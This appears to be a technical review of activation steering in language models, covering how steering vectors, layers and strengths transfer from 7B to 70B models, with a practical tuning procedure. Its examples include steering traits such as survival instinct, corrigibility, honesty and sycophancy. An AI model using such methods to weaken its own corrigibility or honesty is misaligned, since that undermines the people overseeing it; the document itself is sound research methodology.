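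| Model | Strength range for existing methods | Best COBRAS strength | Gain from contrastive activation addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 20–23 | No clear peak | 8.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 3–4 | about 0.7 | 26.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4–6 | about 0.6 | 18.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13–16 | about 0.4 | 2.9 points |

Growth in the residual stream alone is expected to produce a change of a factor of about 1.4 to 3.5 between Llama 2 7B and 70B. The difference between Falcon and Mistral is larger than that. So if settings tuned on Mistral 7B fail on a larger Qwen model, the user can't tell from the failure whether the model's size or its family is responsible.

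Differences in units probably explain much of the spread in coefficients. With COBRAS, where the length of the residual stream doesn't matter, the best strengths for Mistral, Llama and Qwen differ by a factor of less than two, and the models rank in the opposite order. Qwen needs a larger coefficient than Mistral but a smaller rotation, so a high coefficient doesn't mean that a model is hard to steer. The comparison isn't exact, because COBRAS also chooses the direction differently for each activation.

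The gains differ even after tuning, partly because the models start from different baselines. Without steering, 65% of Qwen's answers were truthful and informative, compared with 37% of Mistral's. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the differences, since Falcon started lowest, at 29%, and gained only 8.8 points.

Wu and colleagues also found large differences between model families at similar sizes. The effect was 6.9 in Qwen3-4B, 13.1 in Llama 3.2 3B and 29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Their Qwen3 models had no chat training, while the Llama and Phi models did, so training could account for some of the difference.

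*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models, up to 36 from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of its three methods uses a difference of means, so the results are indirect evidence about the vectors discussed here. Two of the methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. One adds a function vector, the sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, to the residual stream. The other takes a task vector, the activation from a prompt with examples, and uses it to replace the activation at one layer of a prompt without examples. The tasks included finding antonyms, naming capital cities and translating words.

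The table shows the percentage of all model and task combinations in which each method reached a given share of the accuracy that the same model achieved with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | At least half of the accuracy | At least 90% of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, settings searched | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% |

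Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer in all three cases, so the improvement from 20% to 52% comes from searching over strengths from 0.5 to 64 and over the number of attention heads. A user who finds the best layer but keeps the default strength and number of heads can miss a large improvement. The best layers also varied widely between models and tasks.

Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more, while results for smaller models were less consistent. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' depth, width, number of attention heads and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained which models failed. Chat training improved the average results of function vectors but worsened those of task vectors.

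Their third method, DoLa, failed to transfer between two models of the same size. DoLa favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, and its inventors had tested it only on the first generation of Llama. It raised one TruthfulQA score from 0.41 to 0.52 on the original Llama 7B but only from 0.43 to 0.44 on Llama 2 7B, even though Da Silva and colleagues searched for good settings in each model. If the second model had been larger, readers could easily have blamed its size for the smaller gain.

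### When no strength works well

A setting that works on a small model can fail on a larger one, even with η matched exactly, because their safe ranges can differ. The safe range is the range of strengths high enough to change the behaviour but low enough to leave the model usable. Suppose it runs from η = 0.10 to 0.30 in a small model and from 0.20 to 0.25 in a larger one. Settings of 0.15 and 0.28 both work in the small model, but in the larger one 0.15 changes the behaviour too little and 0.28 ruins the text.

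The range may be narrow in some large models. Vitenko's 235B model worked at η = 1.5 but often fell into loops at η = 2. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, the same angle damaged Llama 3.1 70B more than the average model. Neither result compares both limits across several sizes of one model family, so it is unclear whether the range usually narrows with size.

The upper limit on steering strength depends on which abilities the user tests. In experiments by Dalili and colleagues, contrastive activation addition lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 61.6% to 59.8% on MMLU, but from 48.7% to 15.8% on school-level word problems. A user who checked only MMLU would conclude that this strength was safe. If the user then moves to a larger model and tests reasoning for the first time, the failure can appear to be new.

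Some settings fail even on the model they were tuned on. When Raj tested the chosen coefficients on new questions in that model, only 37.5% of those selected under a 1-point limit on lost accuracy still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share was 72.7% with a 3-point limit and 76.8% with a 5-point limit.

Many of the failures at the strictest limit may be due to chance, because Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half of them from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The measured change in accuracy is zero, but its standard error is about 0.5 points, so the lower end of the interval is about 1 point below zero. A setting that doesn't actually reduce accuracy could therefore pass on one set of questions and fail on another.

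Some targets may have no safe range in a small model either. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested difference-of-means steering on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*. They chose the steering strength using separate validation questions and combined scores for the target concept, instruction-following and fluency into one score out of 4.

In Gemma 2 9B, steering scored about 3 on broad targets such as enthusiasm, but only about 0.1 on specific expressions, such as including the word "hooray". Instructions in the prompt scored about 3 on both. Stronger steering often failed to produce the exact expression even when it damaged the rest of the answer. A target that specific would therefore be a poor test of whether steering still works at 70 billion parameters.

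The same problem can arise if the vector built for the larger model captures the behaviour less well than the old one did. Measuring how clearly the activations of the two sets of examples separate may help detect this, but the evidence is mixed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success across model families. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, reports that such measures don't predict it. It also found that larger sets of examples allow stronger steering, so a fair comparison between two models should use the same number of examples for both.

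A more direct test is to compare the vector with meaningless ones. Raj used random vectors of the same length and vectors built from examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors had much larger effects. If a new vector does no better than the meaningless ones, changing the coefficient is unlikely to help.

### Telling the failures apart

A steering vector applied at the wrong layer and one that is too short can both leave the text unchanged, so the user has to measure more than the final behaviour to tell these failures apart. The table lists a measurement for each kind of failure.

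| Cause | Typical sign | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer index | The effect appears at other layers | ℓ/L in both models, then the effect at several layers with η held constant |
| Wrong units | The text doesn't change, or it breaks down completely | Lengths of the vector and the stream in both models, which give η |
| Weak vector | Meaningless vectors work about as well | Effect of random and shuffled-label vectors of the same length |
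| Different family or training | The settings also fail on a small model from the new family | The old relative depth and η, tested on that small model |
| Narrower safe range | The text breaks down before the behaviour changes enough | Behaviour and general ability at gradually increasing η |
| Real resistance | Answers start off steered and then return to normal | Separate scores for the beginning and end of each answer, and the number of restarts |

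The layer and the units are the easiest to check, and the user should correct them together. In the earlier example, a unit vector with α = 8 gave η = 0.20 in the smaller model but only 0.09 at the matching layer of the larger one. Suppose those layers are 13 of 32 and 33 of 80, and the stream's norm at layer 13 of the larger model is 50. Copying both the layer number and the coefficient gives η = 0.16 at a layer that is much too early. Correcting only the layer lowers η to 0.09, which could make layer 33 look worse than layer 13.

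To test for a family effect, the user needs a model from the new family that is about as large as the old model and has had the same kind of training as the target model. If the old settings fail on this model too, size isn't needed to explain the failure. If they work on it but fail on the larger model, the cause is more likely to be something that changes with size, although the two models may still differ in their training data.

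A larger model can show a smaller steering effect without resisting the vector. The first check is to compare log-odds instead of probabilities, since probabilities can make a more confident model look less responsive. The second is to measure the residual stream's component along the steering vector, with and without steering, a few layers after the vector is added. If the two measurements match, later layers have cancelled the vector. If they still differ but the behaviour hasn't changed, the later layers may not be using that direction, and a different layer or a better vector may work.

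When a steered answer recovers partway through, the user can give its off-topic opening to the same model without steering. If the model starts over at least as often without steering, as Llama 3.3 70B did, the text alone is enough to trigger the restart.

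## How small can the search on a new model be?

A search over three layers and five coefficients can probably replace most of a full sweep. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this search typically recovered nearly all of the best layer's improvement in models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters, the evidence covers only a search limited to 15 of the 80 layers.

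### What a full sweep costs

Herbster and colleagues swept all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B with five fixed coefficients. Their honesty test has 112 prompts, so one trait and one steering method take

80 × 5 × 112 = 44,800

responses. Their two projection methods have seven coefficients each and take 62,720. A judge model then scores every response twice, once for the trait and once for coherence. Steering at three layers instead of 80 would take only 3 × 5 × 112 = 1,680 responses.

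Each response also takes more compute in a larger model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a 70B model does about ten times as much arithmetic per token as a 7B one. If the 7B model has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, there are also 2.5 times as many layers to try, so the full sweep takes about 25 times as much compute. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers but uses 22 billion parameters per token, so its sweep would take about nine times as much compute as the 7B model's.

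*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B took about five minutes to write 100 responses of up to 256 tokens on two H100 GPUs. At that speed, 44,800 responses would take about 37 hours and 1,680 would take about 84 minutes. Herbster and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 tokens, so their responses could take about four times as long.

Using fewer prompts also saves time. Herbster and colleagues point out that the differences between layers are large compared with the uncertainty in each score. At their best fixed-coefficient setting for honesty, the uncertainty was 2.9 points with 112 prompts and would be about twice that with 28. Testing 28 prompts is therefore enough to reject a layer where honesty stays near its unsteered score of 24, but not to choose between layers that score 72 and 75.

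Multiple-choice questions take even less compute, because scoring an answer requires one pass through the model instead of generating hundreds of tokens. But settings chosen this way may not work in free text. Raj applied such settings to open-ended prompts and had a judge score the responses from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved as expected, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. It is therefore better to search on free text when the goal is to steer free text.

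### Ranking layers from activations

Recording activations takes much less compute than generating text. One pass over an example gives its activations at every layer, and the user needs them anyway to build the steering vectors. Hundia and colleagues use these activations to compute a separation score, d′, for each layer, and steer only at the layers that score highest.

To compute d′, they draw a line through the two averages, μ₊ and μ₋, and measure each example's position κ along it. The scale puts the average example of the behaviour at +1 and the average opposite example at −1. Then

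d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √(½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋)))

The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on how widely the examples scatter around their group's average. If the standard deviation in both groups is 0.65, d′ is 2/0.65 = 3.1. If it is 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Doubling every activation leaves d′ unchanged, so we can use it to compare layers with very different norms.

Hundia and colleagues tested the ranking on five behaviours (sycophancy, survival instinct, myopic reward, hallucination and corrigibility) in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In each run, they tried one layer and one coefficient on all the validation prompts. Their full sweep covered layers 10 to 31 with coefficients of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, for a total of 110 runs. Searching only the top-ranked layer takes 5 runs, and searching the top three takes 15. They used the validation results to choose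 a layer and coefficient, then scored that choice on separate test prompts.

The vectors for the open-ended tests came from 128 pairs of responses that the model wrote under opposite system prompts. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut recovered.

| Task | Activations used to build the vector | Top layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
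| Open-ended | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended | Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

In the open-ended tests, a setting counted only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were at least somewhat fluent. This filter matters because a judge can score broken text as if it showed the target behaviour. At a coefficient of 10, Gemma repeated the same question over and over, and the judge still scored the response 3 for corrigibility on a scale from −5 to 5.

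### Where the ranking fails

Even when the median is near 100%, the shortcut can fall far short in individual cases. With vectors averaged over the response, Llama's survival instinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 at the best of the top three layers and to 0.76 at the best layer overall, so the shortcut recovered only about half of the improvement. In Qwen, no layer raised the score for that behaviour by much. With vectors from the last token before the response, Llama's hallucination score reached 0.60 within the top three layers and 0.97 at the best layer overall.

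The last token of the response worked worst, especially in Qwen. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, layers 24 to 30 ranked highest, but the best layers were 14 to 18.

A user can compare d′ between layers but not between ways of building the vector, because a high d′ doesn't mean the ranking is reliable. Vectors averaged over the response gave a more reliable ranking than vectors from the last token before the response, even though their largest d′ values were at most 6.9, compared with 15.6 to 29.3 for the last-token vectors.

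Hundia and colleagues compared their ranking only with the full sweep. If most middle layers work, three layers picked at random might also recover much of the improvement. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, ran a comparison with random layers for a closely related score, the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the difference between the two groups. For groups of equal size, this share is

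d′²/(d′² + 4)

so the two scores rank layers identically when computed from the same activations. (Nguyen and colleagues first rescale each coordinate, which can change the order.) They steered five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards six persona traits. The layer with the highest score beat a random layer in only two of the five models.

This doesn't refute the results for d′, because Nguyen and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 at every layer, while Hundia and colleagues tried five coefficients. A good layer with a short steering vector can look poor at a coefficient of 1. Still, the comparison means we can't credit the ranking with all of the 89% and 100% until someone tests random layers in the same way.

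The evidence at 70 billion parameters is indirect but gives reason for caution. Herbster and colleagues plotted the same ratio, which they call Cohen's d, at four layers of Llama 3.3 70B. For honesty, it peaked around layer 32 and then levelled off, but steering worked best at layer 26. Because the ratio differs so little among the later layers, the top three layers could all be deep ones where steering restores little honesty. Ranking only the middle layers would avoid this.

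Greater width may also worsen the inflation in d′ that comes from measuring it on the same examples that define the line. If the two groups didn't differ at all and every coordinate varied independently, d′ would still be about √(2d/n), where d is the width and n is the number of examples in each group. With 128 pairs, that is about 8 for a width of 4,096 and 11 for 8,192. Real coordinates are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, and the user can avoid most of it by computing d′ on pairs that weren't used to build the vector.

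### Other ways to narrow the layers

The alternative that requires the least work is a default setting. In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) build vectors automatically from the questions a model answers correctly and incorrectly. They recommend a layer in the middle third of the network and a coefficient of about 1. In the three models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering usually worked best around layer 14 of 32. The same relative depth in an 80-layer model is layer 35, and the middle third is roughly layers 27 to 53.

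These defaults are a reasonable starting point, but the paper's main results come from settings searched separately for each task. The search also covered only layers 8 to 25 and tested no coefficients between 1 and 4, so 2 or 3 might have worked better. That gap matters because Robertson and colleagues found the best coefficients between 2 and 4.5 for the 14 concepts where an unscaled difference of means worked best in Llama 3.3 70B. Their vectors come from whole responses and Cui and Chen's from the last token of a prompt, which could explain some of the difference.

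Robertson and colleagues also tested the only one of these shortcuts that has been tried on a 70B model. At each layer, they take the difference between the activations for each contrasting pair of prompts, measured at the last token before the response. They average the cosine similarity over all pairs of these differences. A high average means that different examples give nearly the same direction. They keep the 15 layers with the highest averages and run a Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next layer and coefficient to try.

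They tried this on 20 concepts, including humour, hedging and the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their score is the average of a concept score and a coherence score, both out of 100. Limiting the layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. In Llama, it cut the number by 42.7%, and the best score rose by 0.8 points. Users don't know the best score during a search, so they can't tell when they have reached 95% of it. These figures are therefore more useful for choosing the number of trials in advance than for deciding when to stop.

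The restriction noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Most of these failures occurred when the layers with consistent directions before the response differed from those with consistent directions during it. Adding the 15 best layers from the second list, for a total of 20 to 25, reduced the failures from 8 to 4.

Robertson and colleagues also report that rankings based only on response averages usually missed the most effective layers, whereas d′ gave its best results with response averages. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because Robertson and colleagues scored how well the directions agree, while d′ measures how well the groups separate. A ranking can also miss the best layer and still recover 89% of that layer's improvement.

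In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer was between 24 and 45 for 19 of the 20 concepts. The median over all 20 was layer 31, a relative depth of 0.39. The exception was a professional tone, for which steering worked best at layer 5 with a coefficient of 1. The model already writes that way, so weak steering at almost any layer was probably enough.

The other recent methods have been tested only on smaller models. LayerNavigator starts with the separation score and adds a measure of how well the pairs agree in direction. TopoSteer favours layers where the differences between pairs are widely spread, as measured by the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. More spread tends to lower d′, so the two methods can rank the same layers in opposite orders. W2S-Multi steers at candidate layers on labelled prompts and learns which layers suit which prompt.

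| Method | Basis for choosing layers | Largest model tested (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Default layer | Position in the middle third | 8 |
| Scan, then a window | Steering at every layer, then more coefficients at nine | 8 |
| d′ | Separation of the two groups | 9 |
| Opposite-sign rule | Signs of the two average projections | 9 |
| LayerNavigator | Separation and agreement between pairs | 32 |
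| TopoSteer | Spread of the differences between pairs | 32 |
| W2S-Multi | Results of steering on labelled prompts | 32 |
| Alignment before the response | Agreement between pairs | 70 |

Nguyen and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen2.5 32B, but the results don't show whether any of them is better than the others. Without steering, the model gave the trait's answer a probability of 82.7%. With steering at one layer, the probability was between 82.8% and 83.4% for every method, including picking the layer at random. A coefficient of 1 barely steered this model, so the choice of layer could hardly affect the result.

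Across all five models, TopoSteer's standard version beat LayerNavigator in 7 of 15 comparisons and lost in 7. A version that ignores the length of the differences won 10 and lost 4, with its largest gains in Qwen2.5 3B. For conscientiousness in that model, it selected layers 33 to 35 of 36 and reached 84.9%, while LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%. Since the score is the probability of a "Yes" or "No", this result doesn't show that steering at the last layers would work in free text.

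Measuring the effect of steering worked better than ranking by activations. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about 16 minutes instead of 8. Part of its advantage may come from choosing different layers for each prompt. Still, a small number of steering trials seems worth the extra time.

### Choosing the coefficient

With a few candidate layers, the user can test about five strengths at each. The small model's relative strength, η, is a sensible centre for the grid. Vitenko's tuned strengths for one direction differed by a factor of two across four sizes of Qwen3, and a grid from half to twice the old value covers a change of that size either way. If η was 0.20, the grid would be 0.10, 0.14, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. For a unit vector and a stream of norm 90, the coefficients would be 9, 12.7, 18, 25.5 and 36. If the best result comes from either end, the user should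 extend the grid.

The user should also set a limit on how much general ability the model may lose before looking at the results. When Cui and Chen chose strengths only by their effect on the target behaviour, the search went as high as 32 for sycophancy, and accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 21 points. Capping the strength at 5 reduced the average loss to 9 points for sycophancy and truthfulness together.

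A limit protects only the abilities it covers. Raj's 3-point limit didn't cover GSM8K word problems, and the chosen settings lowered accuracy on them by 10.2 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, but the average loss is large enough to justify testing reasoning if the user cares about it.

A stricter limit needs more test questions. In the earlier example, where steering changes 4% of answers but leaves accuracy unchanged, the 95% margin of error is about 1 point with 1,500 questions, 2 points with 400 and 3.2 points with 150. With 150 questions, even a harmless setting would usually fail a 3-point limit applied to the lower end of the interval. The same problem may help explain why so few of Raj's settings survived on new questions under a 1-point limit.

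The final score has to come from prompts that weren't used to choose the setting, as in Wu and colleagues' held-out selection. Suppose 15 settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, because the user picked it for being the highest. A smaller search reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

The best setting can also depend on the judge. When Robertson and colleagues had three language models score the same responses from Gemma 3 27B, all three rated the same setting best for only 9 of the 20 concepts. They largely agreed on how well each concept could be steered, so the competing settings were probably about equally good. When two settings score nearly the same, the one that steers less strongly is safer.

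### A procedure for moving from 7B to 70B

The steps below are for moving from a 32-layer Llama model to Llama 3.3 70B, starting from a known η. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

1. Build new vectors. The user has the 70B model write contrasting responses, averages the activations over each response and computes the difference of means at every layer. Experiments support this step at 70B, where both Herbster and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues steered successfully with vectors built from response averages.

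2. Measure the norm of the stream at each candidate layer, using the kind of tokens that will be steered. This step follows from the definition of η.

3. Limit the search to layers 24 to 45. This range comes from Robertson and colleagues' experiments on the same model, and the best layers for honesty and compassion also fall inside it. Using the same relative depths in another Llama model is an inference. Qwen models will probably need a later range.

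4. Rank these layers by d′ on pairs that weren't used to build the vectors, and keep the top three that are at least three layers apart. Experiments support the ranking only at 8 and 9 billion parameters. The spacing is an inference. Three neighbouring layers cover 9% of a 32-layer model but less than 4% of an 80-layer one.

5. Steer at the three layers with five strengths, from half to twice the old η. With 112 prompts, this takes 1,680 responses. Hundia and colleagues tested a search of this size on the smaller models, but the range of strengths is an inference from Vitenko's results.

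6. Try one layer on each side of the winner, about two layers away, with three strengths. This adds 672 responses and is an inference from how narrow the band of good layers seems to be. If the best result is still poor, the user can run a Bayesian search over the 15 best-aligned layers. Robertson and colleagues tested that search at 70B with a budget of 50 trials, or about 5,000 responses.

7. Drop every setting that breaks the limits. Herbster and colleagues required at least 90% of normal coherence at 70B. The limit on lost ability rests on Raj's experiments with 7B and 8B models.

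8. Fix the layer and coefficient, then compare the steered model with the unsteered one and with a random vector of the same length on 112 new prompts. This takes 336 responses. Raj tested this kind of confirmation, again only on 7B and 8B models.

Without the Bayesian search, these steps take 2,688 responses, or 6% of the full sweep. At the speed that Robertson and colleagues report, Llama 3.3 70B would generate them in about two and a quarter hours on two H100 GPUs, not counting judging and the tests of general ability.
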